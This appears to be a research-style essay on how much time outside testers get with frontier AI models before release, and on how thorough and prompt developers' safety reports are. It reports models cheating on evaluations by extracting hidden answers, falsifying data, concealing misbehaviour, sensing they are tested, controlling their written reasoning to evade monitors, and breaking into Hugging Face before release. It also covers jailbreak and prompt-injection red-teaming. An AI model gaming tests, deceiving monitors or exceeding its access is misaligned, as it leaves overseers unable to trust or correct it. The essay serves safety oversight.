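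Outsiders have tried to use developers' publications to estimate how much priority they give to safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, describes collecting the titles of companies' research outputs and using one of Google's Gemini models to classify each by whether it concerns safety. This method can show what a company chooses to publish, but it is a poor guide to how much computing power goes to safety, because a paper that needed one processor counts as much as one that needed thousands.

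Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI systems used about 12%. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the estimate has a stated denominator and period, but it covers only one week and excludes the computing power that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If Anthropic's split was similar, safety work used about 3% of its total computing power.

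## How much time do testers get before a model is released?

A developer can spread safety research over several years, but pre-deployment tests have to fit between the time a model is nearly finished and its release. The developer largely controls both dates and rarely publishes how long that period lasts. Most of the available figures come from outside testers, anonymous staff, or brief mentions in system cards.

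### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its newer models from months to days. Its eight sources were all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They said that OpenAI had allowed six months to review GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that testers discovered some concerning abilities only after two months. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* adds that some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless".

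The two months of GPT-4 testing are the report's best evidence for long testing windows, since a one-week test would have missed those abilities. But the testers had few existing tests for dangerous abilities in 2022, so they probably spent part of that time working out what to look for. A team that only had to repeat their tests could now finish much sooner, though it would still need time to find an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

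The six-month figure comes from the newspaper's sources. OpenAI has said that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but not how long each expert had access to the model.

A testing window can mean the time testers had with any version of a model or the time they had with something close to the released one. The reported figures for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, differ widely. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into a single week. According to OpenAI's system card, outside red-teamers had access to successive versions from early March, about two and a half months before the launch. These accounts could both be true if the red-teamers spent the spring on unfinished versions and OpenAI left its final tests until the last week.

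### Testing windows since 2024

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the windows that developers and evaluators have published. The author used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The list leaves out models for which nobody gave a duration, so it may not be representative. The table gives its main entries since September 2024, with a newer one from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Three of the testers are new here: Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

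| Model and release | Outside tester | Time for testing | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, earlier checkpoint | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR |
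| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and AISI | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |
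| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

Some of these figures are less precise than they look. OpenAI's system card for o3 gives 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly seven days before its launch, so "less than a week" must refer to usable testing time.

Testing periods haven't shrunk steadily. METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, but three weeks with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and again with GPT-5 that summer. The two shortest periods are both from 2026, but those were for tests by AISI and Apollo, and METR may have had longer with models from the same months. METR (2026) gives no duration for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July. Apollo Research's list of evaluations, *A Science of Scheming*, gives none for Gemini 4 Argon,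 the Google model Apollo assessed in October.

Testers' complaints suggest that things got worse in 2026. In July, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy think tank IAPS, lists Apollo, METR and CAISI as lacking the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

These figures mostly leave out the developers' own testing, which may last much longer. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. That is a good reason not to treat Apollo's three days as the total testing time. But some of the Financial Times' sources worked at OpenAI, so the shortage of time in 2025 apparently affected internal testing too.

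### What a short window rules out

In their January 2026 paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues classify testing periods by length. At one extreme, evaluators get no access before release. Short periods last up to about three weeks, and evaluators usually find only obvious weaknesses in that time. Long periods last at least 20 business days, or about a month, giving evaluators time to design, adapt and debug their own tests. The longest exceed 20 business days, and the paper recommends them for experimental methods that examine a model's internal workings.

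Nearly every window in the table is too short by this standard. The possible exception is GPT-5, which METR received on July 10, 2025, four weeks before its release on August 7. If METR kept access until the day before release, it had the model for exactly 20 business days, though its evaluation took three weeks.

When testers are short of time, the first work they drop is designing new tests. Apollo received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment. Readers of Anthropic's system card could at least see that the assessment was missing. If an evaluator instead runs last year's tests in the same few days, the result looks like a pass, even though no new tests were developed.

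A short window also makes it hard to test what a model does when it can act. The evaluator needs software, called a scaffold, that gives the model tools, carries out its commands, returns the results and keeps the task going for hours. A new model may use its tools differently or break the scaffold, which someone then has to fix. AISI ran four tests of whether GPT-6 Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, none of which required the model to act. AISI could not complete its agentic tests, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could enable it to evade monitors, but it did not directly test whether Astra could evade them.

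A single long task can take up most of a short testing window. OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser without human guidance. The model took 29 hours to break into a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An outside tester with three days could run that 41-hour exercise only once, with no time for a full second attempt if a software fault made the first one fail.

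METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why testers may need to revise a test and repeat it. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated how long a task could be, measured by the time a human would need, for the model to succeed on half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A better one would require tasks that are harder to cheat on and new runs on all of them. METR didn't blame a lack of time, but no evaluator could do that work in a few days at the end of a testing period.

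Usage caps on the testers' shared connection to the model can further limit how much testing fits in the time available. The hacking evaluation described earlier, with 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, could use almost 27 billion tokens. If a tester's share of the connection were 2 million tokens a minute, an invented figure, the evaluation would take up to about nine days. A tester with a week would have to drop tasks or cut the token budget, and a smaller budget makes models look less capable.

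OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra. Apollo had high-throughput access for two of its three days and used it for a large number of runs. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Apollo did not regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence about its alignment either way. At the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% and 51% of samples, so it may have behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

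Running one test ten thousand times measures a model's behaviour in that test very precisely, but it can't show whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. To find out, Apollo would have needed to build more realistic situations or investigate how the model's suspicion affected its behaviour. Both take time, and Apollo cited the short testing time as one reason for its caution.

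Better access can make up for some of the lost time. Charnock and colleagues suggest, for example, letting evaluators see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words, which gives them precise results from fewer runs. But they point out that deeper access usually takes longer to use. An evaluator with three days could make little use of a thousand pages of internal test results, for instance.

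### Are earlier checkpoints good enough?

A developer can give testers more time without delaying a launch by letting them start on an earlier checkpoint. METR had three weeks with earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that testing earlier versions instead of the released one was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final models.

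OpenAI may have been right about o3, but outsiders could not check. OpenAI's later findings on Astra show that an important property can change late in training. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI's monitors read this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can control what it writes there can hide things from the monitors. On a test of this ability, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra's control increased especially during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A tester with a checkpoint from early in that stage would probably have underestimated the problem.

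The released product also includes safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and these can change after testing. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not verify the final version of the safeguards that was released to the public. The newsletter doesn't give the reason, so lack of time may not have been the obstacle.

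OpenAI has since given some testers versions much closer to the released model. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo's version of Astra was "near-final". This addresses much of the criticism from 2025 but makes the shortage of time worse. The final checkpoint is ready only at the end of development, so testers who wait for it have little time unless the developer postpones the launch.

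Developers can reduce this conflict by giving testers access twice. They could use an early checkpoint for several weeks to build their tests and find faults in them, then spend a few days running the finished tests on the final version. If the developer published both sets of results, readers could see whether the two versions were nearly identical. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, but finished two weeks before the release.

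### Can automation replace the lost weeks?

OpenAI's other main reply was that automated tests had made its work more efficient, and it has since published evidence for this. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, also gave his opinion that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

For Astra, OpenAI used AI systems to search for jailbreaks. One part of the search took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, counting only the model under attack. To do that in a week, OpenAI would have needed about 1,200 such chips running day and night. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

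Automation can save weeks on this sort of problem, where a machine can try a huge number of attacks and check which ones worked. It helps less when nobody yet knows what to measure or how to interpret a low score, as with Apollo's results on Astra. People also still find weaknesses that a developer's tests miss. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, a year after OpenAI had defended its shorter testing by pointing to automation.

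The developer also gains more from automation than outside testers do. OpenAI's automated attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find. The testers who spoke to Axios had usage caps, so they would still have to wait for the model to answer however much they automated.

### Promises, expectations and launch dates

None of the short windows clearly broke a promise about testing time, because the developers had made almost no such promises. The White House and Seoul commitments include outside testing but set no minimum number of days. OpenAI's six months of testing on GPT-4 created an expectation, but the company could spend less time on later models without breaking a promise. The main public benchmark is in the EU's code of practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

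The Financial Times report did include one complaint about a more specific promise, OpenAI's commitment to test how far someone could get with a version of its models adapted for misuse, such as developing biological weapons. Such tests require fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised data, and help from outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models.

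OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. The reply doesn't address the company's own commitment, though it would be a good answer to an accusation of breaking a rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, feared the company was not keeping that commitment for its most advanced models. OpenAI broke the commitment if it covered every major new model, and could have said which models it covered if it was narrower.

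The sources blamed o3's short testing time on the launch date, saying OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI among them. Anthropic acknowledged the tight timing for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the model's system card, which describes the arrangement with outside testers as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". Both companies could have given testers two more weeks by delaying the launch.

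A shortage of evaluators may have contributed in other cases. Apollo's list shows that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that Apollo worked on both. It assessed OpenAI's model but declined to assess Anthropic's. Apollo cited the time needed to develop experiments, and nothing published shows whether more staff would have changed its decision.

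Astra is the hardest case to explain by a rush to launch. In late August, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying the model while it reconsidered its safety practices. OpenAI released it on September 3, but Apollo still had only three days to test it. OpenAI has not explained why. The final version may have been ready late, or OpenAI's new security controls may have delayed outside access. The case shows that a later launch gives testers more time only if the developer uses the delay for that.

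Frequent releases make long testing windows hard to sustain. Apollo's list includes eight OpenAI releases from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026, on average eight weeks apart. Testing each model for twenty business days would take up half of that interval. If each model were tested for six months, about three would be in testing at once, and each would be several versions out of date when it went on sale. A company that delays releases for testing also loses customers to competitors that don't. These are serious reasons not to return to the GPT-4 schedule, but they don't justify giving testers only three days.

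Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a simpler explanation for the short windows. Developers give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Chan thinks the lack of time, the limited access and the expensive benchmarks all result from this. Testers are in a weak position to demand another two weeks with a model when they need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next one.

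### Is release the right deadline?

Some evaluators think the debate over how many days testers get before release focuses on the wrong stage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

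Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes an alternative. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. A model might have both traits by the end of training but show its aims openly earlier, which an evaluator who saw only the final checkpoint would miss.

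Apollo proposes three kinds of access, which developers could introduce gradually. Evaluators could test checkpoints from different points in training, inspect the training data and tasks, and review what the developer did when it noticed bad behaviour. The review matters because a developer that repeatedly trains away visible misbehaviour may end up with a model that hides it better.

Testing during training would also ease the conflict with the launch date. A test of the final checkpoint delays the release for as long as it lasts, but evaluators can examine earlier checkpoints while training continues, so Apollo expects no slowdown. That seems right for the tests themselves, though the developer would still have to decide whether to stop the run if a result was worrying.

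The case for testing during training is plausible but unproven. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to test for it properly, even with perfect access. Apollo also plans to offer such assessments. Developers would have to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets, including training data and methods. But METR also sees a limit to what tests before release can establish. After finding that GPT-5.6 Sol openly cheated and concealed misbehaviour, it warned that a better-behaved successor might only have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule that out.

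Tests shortly before release are still useful because most people who might use a model to build a weapon or attack a company can't access it until it goes on sale, and the final safeguards aren't ready much earlier. To cover dangers before and after release, UK AISI has outlined a schedule that would include tests when a model surpasses the previous best during training, and again after release when the developer adds tools or outside research makes the model more capable.

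With Astra, OpenAI moved one of its checks earlier by introducing alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it internally, followed by a period of restricted use. Testing at more points also adds work, because a team that examines five checkpoints of each model has up to five times as many results to interpret, possibly while the next model is already in training.

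## Is the testing as thorough, and the reporting as prompt, as promised?

The length of a testing period doesn't show how good the tests were, or whether the developer published the results on time. The most detailed evidence of test quality comes from developers' own system cards. Anthropic's are especially useful because they describe faults in its testing that outsiders could hardly have found. These admissions are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that disclosed less would look better.

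### A model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, has a short section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". It reports that staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure".

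Evaluation infrastructure is the software that gives a model its tasks, carries out its commands and scores its answers. A model with a hidden aim could in principle add an error to this software that scores some of its successes as failures, or explain away a worrying result as a bug. A model could also spoil the results by mistake, if it wrote faulty scoring code and a hurried engineer accepted it. Anthropic warned that when development timelines are compressed, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

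Anthropic judged that the risk from a misaligned model was not significant for two reasons. It believed that models trained by its standard methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests presumably used software that the model had helped to repair. But Anthropic also had reports from people who had tried the model in their work, studies of its internal activity, and a short outside test by AISI. A model that tampered with the test software would still have had to hide its goals in all of these.

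Neither reason covers honest mistakes, though Anthropic had some protection against them. It ran each test of automated AI research 30 times and had Claude compare the results across models. Claude found grading failures and other faults, which Anthropic judged too small to change the overall picture. Claude also found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in a programming test. For the previous model, people had found the same problem by reading transcripts. So AI help improved the testing in at least one respect, though it also created a new risk.

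In its admission, Anthropic mentioned a shortage of time but not of staff. It set its own release date, so it could have had more time by launching later. Anthropic also called its safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 the most comprehensive it had attempted. Both can be true, because a team that runs more tests in the same number of weeks has less time to check each one.

### When the tests no longer settle the question

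Anthropic's safety framework at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. To show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic used tasks much easier than that job. A model that fails these tasks cannot do the job, but one that passes might not be able to either. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, including the first three in this table.

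| Test | Level set or estimated by Anthropic | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300 times faster, about 40 hours of expert work | 427 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster, 4 to 8 hours of expert work | 34 times |
| Small research projects like Anthropic's own | Score of 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex cases, about 40 hours of expert work | 66% |

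Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out a model having reached the threshold, and that it would probably stop using them. It called its case for placing Opus 4.6 below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

The decision then rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. All of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

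Anthropic had a reason to question the five who said "yes", because several had given other answers that didn't fit, for example that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. But Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, and if it rechecks only the "yes" answers, the number of them can only fall. It also hadn't decided beforehand how many "yes" answers would be too many. It expected a model above the threshold to get "many affirmative responses", and it's unclear whether five out of sixteen counts as many.

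A mistake here would have had limited consequences. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security it already had and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks of a model with misaligned goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for models stronger than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on subjective judgements like this one. It released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and published the promised case, called a Sabotage Risk Report, on February 10. In a later correction to the card, Anthropic changed its description of the promise from "all future models" to "all future frontier models", which could exempt some models.

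By February, Anthropic lacked harder tests and couldn't quickly build them, because nobody can design and validate dozens of week-long tasks in a few days. But it already knew of the problem the previous November, when it wrote in the card for Opus 4.5 that confidently ruling out the thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult. It has not published how many people it then assigned to building new tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it responded too slowly or the problem was too hard.

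Anthropic had similar difficulties testing for other dangers. Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its hacking tests, and the company said it could no longer use them to track progress. In biology, Anthropic ran a trial in which experts used a model to help plan how to make a virus that is difficult to produce. The plans contained an average of 8.4 critical errors with Opus 4, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The three groups had two, four and three days respectively, so Opus 4.6 may have seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 because its group had less time, as Anthropic acknowledged. All three averages were well above the number of errors at which Anthropic would have become concerned.

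### Did the testing of later models improve?

According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and a 232-page card for Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. The company withheld Mythos Preview from general release but used it to review part of the Opus 4.7 card.

According to Mythos Preview's review, quoted in the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, the alignment assessment was "assembled under real time pressure", and its authors would have preferred more time to resolve some open questions. There was also less evidence from use of the model inside Anthropic than for some earlier releases. Anthropic published the review and wrote that it broadly agreed with these limitations.

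Anthropic chose to release Opus 4.7 with one important result still unexplained. When it suppressed the internal activity that corresponds to the model recognising a test, the model became more deceptive, and the increase was slightly larger than in earlier models. The effect was small in absolute terms, but it suggests that ordinary tests may make the model look more honest than it would be elsewhere. More time might have helped Anthropic explain the result.

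A model's review is weaker evidence than an independent audit. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, points out that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the text fairly summarised the company's internal investigations, not whether the investigations had reached the right conclusion. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, argued that such reviews could still help, because outsiders may find it easier to trust a report of what a model concluded than a company's judgement of itself. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suggested giving the model deliberately unreasonable summaries to see whether it would object, and without such a check it is hard to know how much the model's approval means.

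By late May Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4.8, and its *System Card* (2026) for that model includes another review by Mythos Preview. The review mentions gaps, such as the lack of a test for whether Opus 4.8 games its training by behaving well in order to score well, but it doesn't mention time pressure. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this gaming. The company also found that Mythos Preview, unless told otherwise, would look up its review of Opus 4.7 and write a very similar one.

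*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, warns that agreement among the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 may reflect shared assumptions, because those models came largely from the same family. The post calls the card particularly thorough and honest about its limits, and does not argue that the model is unsafe.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced some tests that had become too easy. One measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to take control of a model that reads it. On the old browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded. Anthropic then worked with professional red-teamers to build 129 harder scenarios. When the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in 62.8% of them. With the safeguards on, the figure fell to 3.9%. The old test no longer revealed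 a large weakness in the model itself, though the safeguards covered most of it.

Similarly, in programming tasks, an automated attacker called Shade could no longer find attacks that worked on Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan trained a stronger version. Given 200 attempts per scenario, the new version succeeded in 57.5% of scenarios, again with reasoning and without safeguards. Anthropic also ran its first week-long public contest for finding such attacks. These are clear improvements, and they show what a developer can miss when it keeps running tests that have become too easy for its models.

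Anthropic also published a rare figure for human effort. The alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 used "over a hundred hours of expert time". In that time, people inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts, while automated tools generated tens or hundreds of thousands. The invented team of twelve described earlier could do a hundred hours of testing in less than two days. The figure is a minimum and covers one part of the card, so it doesn't show that the assessment was too small. But if Anthropic published it in the same form for every model, readers could see whether the hours kept up with the number of releases.

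Anthropic can sometimes justify doing less. It considered both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 weaker overall than Mythos Preview, whose risks it had already analysed, so it relied partly on that earlier analysis. This saves much work, but any mistake in that analysis carries over to the other models. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it did not think they posed a significant danger.

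According to thezvi, one of the training errors affected Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as well as Mythos Preview. The process that rewarded the models also accidentally judged their written reasoning, and for Opus 4.7 this happened in 7.8% of training episodes. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. The error therefore weakens one source of reassurance about Opus 4.6, though nobody has shown that the model hid anything.

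Outsiders also could not check some important evidence. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's explanation for a recent jump in its models' abilities. Anthropic had interviewed the researchers responsible and concluded that people had made the advances without significant help from AI. It called the interviews its most direct evidence for this, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were commercially sensitive research.

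Later in 2026, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in hacking tests. The new estimate is still reassuring, but Anthropic's February argument depended on its confidence that models trained by its usual methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals. That confidence has since fallen somewhat, so letting a model repair its own tests now needs better safeguards than it seemed to need in February.

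### OpenAI's promise to test specially trained versions

A test can also be too shallow because the developer doesn't try hard enough to bring out what a model can do. Steven Adler made this complaint about OpenAI, which he said had not fully kept its promise to test specially trained versions of its strongest models. He approved of the promise but thought the public should know if OpenAI was not keeping it.

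Such training matters because the ordinary version of a model may refuse a dangerous request or lack practice at the task. A low score is therefore weak evidence of what a determined group could achieve by training the model further. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 show how much the testing method can matter. In the code-speeding test, the model reached a speedup of 190 times with the standard supporting software and 427 times with an experimental version. If Anthropic had used only the standard software, the model would have appeared to fall well short of the 300-times level.

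Anthropic tested some "helpful-only" versions of Opus 4.6, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and based many of its danger assessments on whichever version scored highest. This limits the effect of refusals on the scores but doesn't teach the model any new specialised skill, so it is less demanding than what OpenAI had promised, at least as Adler understood the promise.

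OpenAI replied that no standard required this kind of training. It could also reasonably argue that other methods are good enough for some models. Training every major model this way would take suitable data, experts and computing power, and each new version would need its own tests. But OpenAI did not cite a lack of any of these. The public evidence suggests a dispute about interpretation, perhaps combined with a decision to put the effort elsewhere, rather than a shortage of staff.

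### Reports that came late

Even thorough testing does little for outsiders until the developer reports it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card.

Under the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish a report on each major release within scope, covering safety tests, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. It had also agreed to a code of conduct from the G7 group of countries in October 2023, and then to the Seoul commitments, both of which called for public reporting. Nolan and Kahn thought the model almost certainly fell within the White House scope, because Google described it as leading common benchmarks.

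A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with further safety information was "forthcoming". The spokesperson had first said this on April 2. Google did not answer when they asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing. That question concerns another of the Seoul promises, which was to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks. Google published a model card later in April.

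Earlier that year, OpenAI had similarly launched Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before publishing its system card. Nolan and Kahn give no explanation from OpenAI. They also mention criticism of Meta's published report on its Llama 4 models, which was short and lacked detail.

No published evidence shows that a shortage of staff delayed either report. A shortage of testers is an especially poor explanation for Google's delay, because the company said it had finished the tests before release. The remaining work was to write, check and approve a document. A few overloaded specialists might have delayed that work, but Google could have assigned more people or launched two weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, blamed a "competitive rush to dominate the field". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet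 Institute also thought that commercial pressure was lowering standards. Their explanation is plausible, but both were judging from outside the companies.

The White House text lists what a report should contain but sets no deadline, so a company could publish weeks after launch and argue that it had kept its word. But people start using a model the day it comes out, and that is when they most need to know its limitations. A report that appears a month later also can't help outsiders question the decision to release the model.

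Publishing a report promptly can make it less thorough. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.7 on launch day, but with an assessment that it agreed was rushed. For Opus 4.6, it compromised by announcing at launch that the Sabotage Risk Report would follow shortly. It released the report five days later, so the public did not have it when the model went on sale. To publish a careful report on launch day, a developer has to finish testing earlier or launch later.

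OpenAI has since begun reporting how many days some outside testers had, in its cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This helps readers judge how much weight to give those tests, although it doesn't show how many people at OpenAI worked on the rest of the testing.

### What the scores of sixteen companies can show

Individual cases may be unrepresentative. In the most systematic comparison, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using 30 indicators per company and only what the companies had published themselves. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed in 75.6% of cases. The whole group then discussed the disagreements, many of which they attribute to the vague wording of the commitments.

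Scores varied widely around the 53% average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024 and had less time to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with about 41% for the other ten companies.

The average is also somewhat inflated. The companies scored highest, at 92%, on the commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound, but several got full marks because they made no models that generate either. Without that commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%. The average for red-teaming was just 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic received full marks for it.

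The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the summary and 23% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which the researchers give zero in one place and full marks in another. Both averages are low, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves, so poor disclosure doesn't necessarily mean poor security.

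The indicator closest to capacity is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, which deals with misuse of its products. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources, authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, did so. Google got its point for including trust and safety assessments in its launch preparations, and Inflection for authorising its team to use a full range of tools against malicious users. These are evidence that the teams had authority, but they don't show how many people the teams had or how much work was waiting for them. Anthropic and OpenAI got zero, but their teams may have been larger and busier than Inflection's.

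A score based on disclosure can therefore understate or overstate a company's capacity. Adobe, for instance, described red-teaming its image model but got no point because it was unclear which risks the work covered. A company that documents its red-teaming gets the same single point regardless of how many testers it has or how much time they had. The researchers chose yes-or-no scores to reduce subjectivity, and they acknowledge that this leaves out useful information.

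In Wang and colleagues' study, which covered 2024, OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, and it did publish such research. But that year its Superalignment team reportedly failed to get the computing power it asked for and then closed. The study excluded leaks and press reports so that every company controlled the evidence about itself. This was fair to the companies, but it meant that the best available evidence of a shortfall could not affect the score.

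The scores also go out of date quickly. Google received 86% for public reporting, based on evidence up to December 2024, but about three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A company that reported well on its last model may not have enough staff to do the same for the next one, or may be unwilling to delay the release. The researchers would have needed figures such as staff hours per release to measure this, but the White House commitments never required companies to publish them.

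## Was anyone free to act on warnings and incidents?

Developers can plan tests and reports around a release date, but not incidents. A company can keep a promise to stop an incident quickly only if it has people on duty who have nothing more urgent to do and the authority to interrupt other teams' work.

### Why responders need idle time

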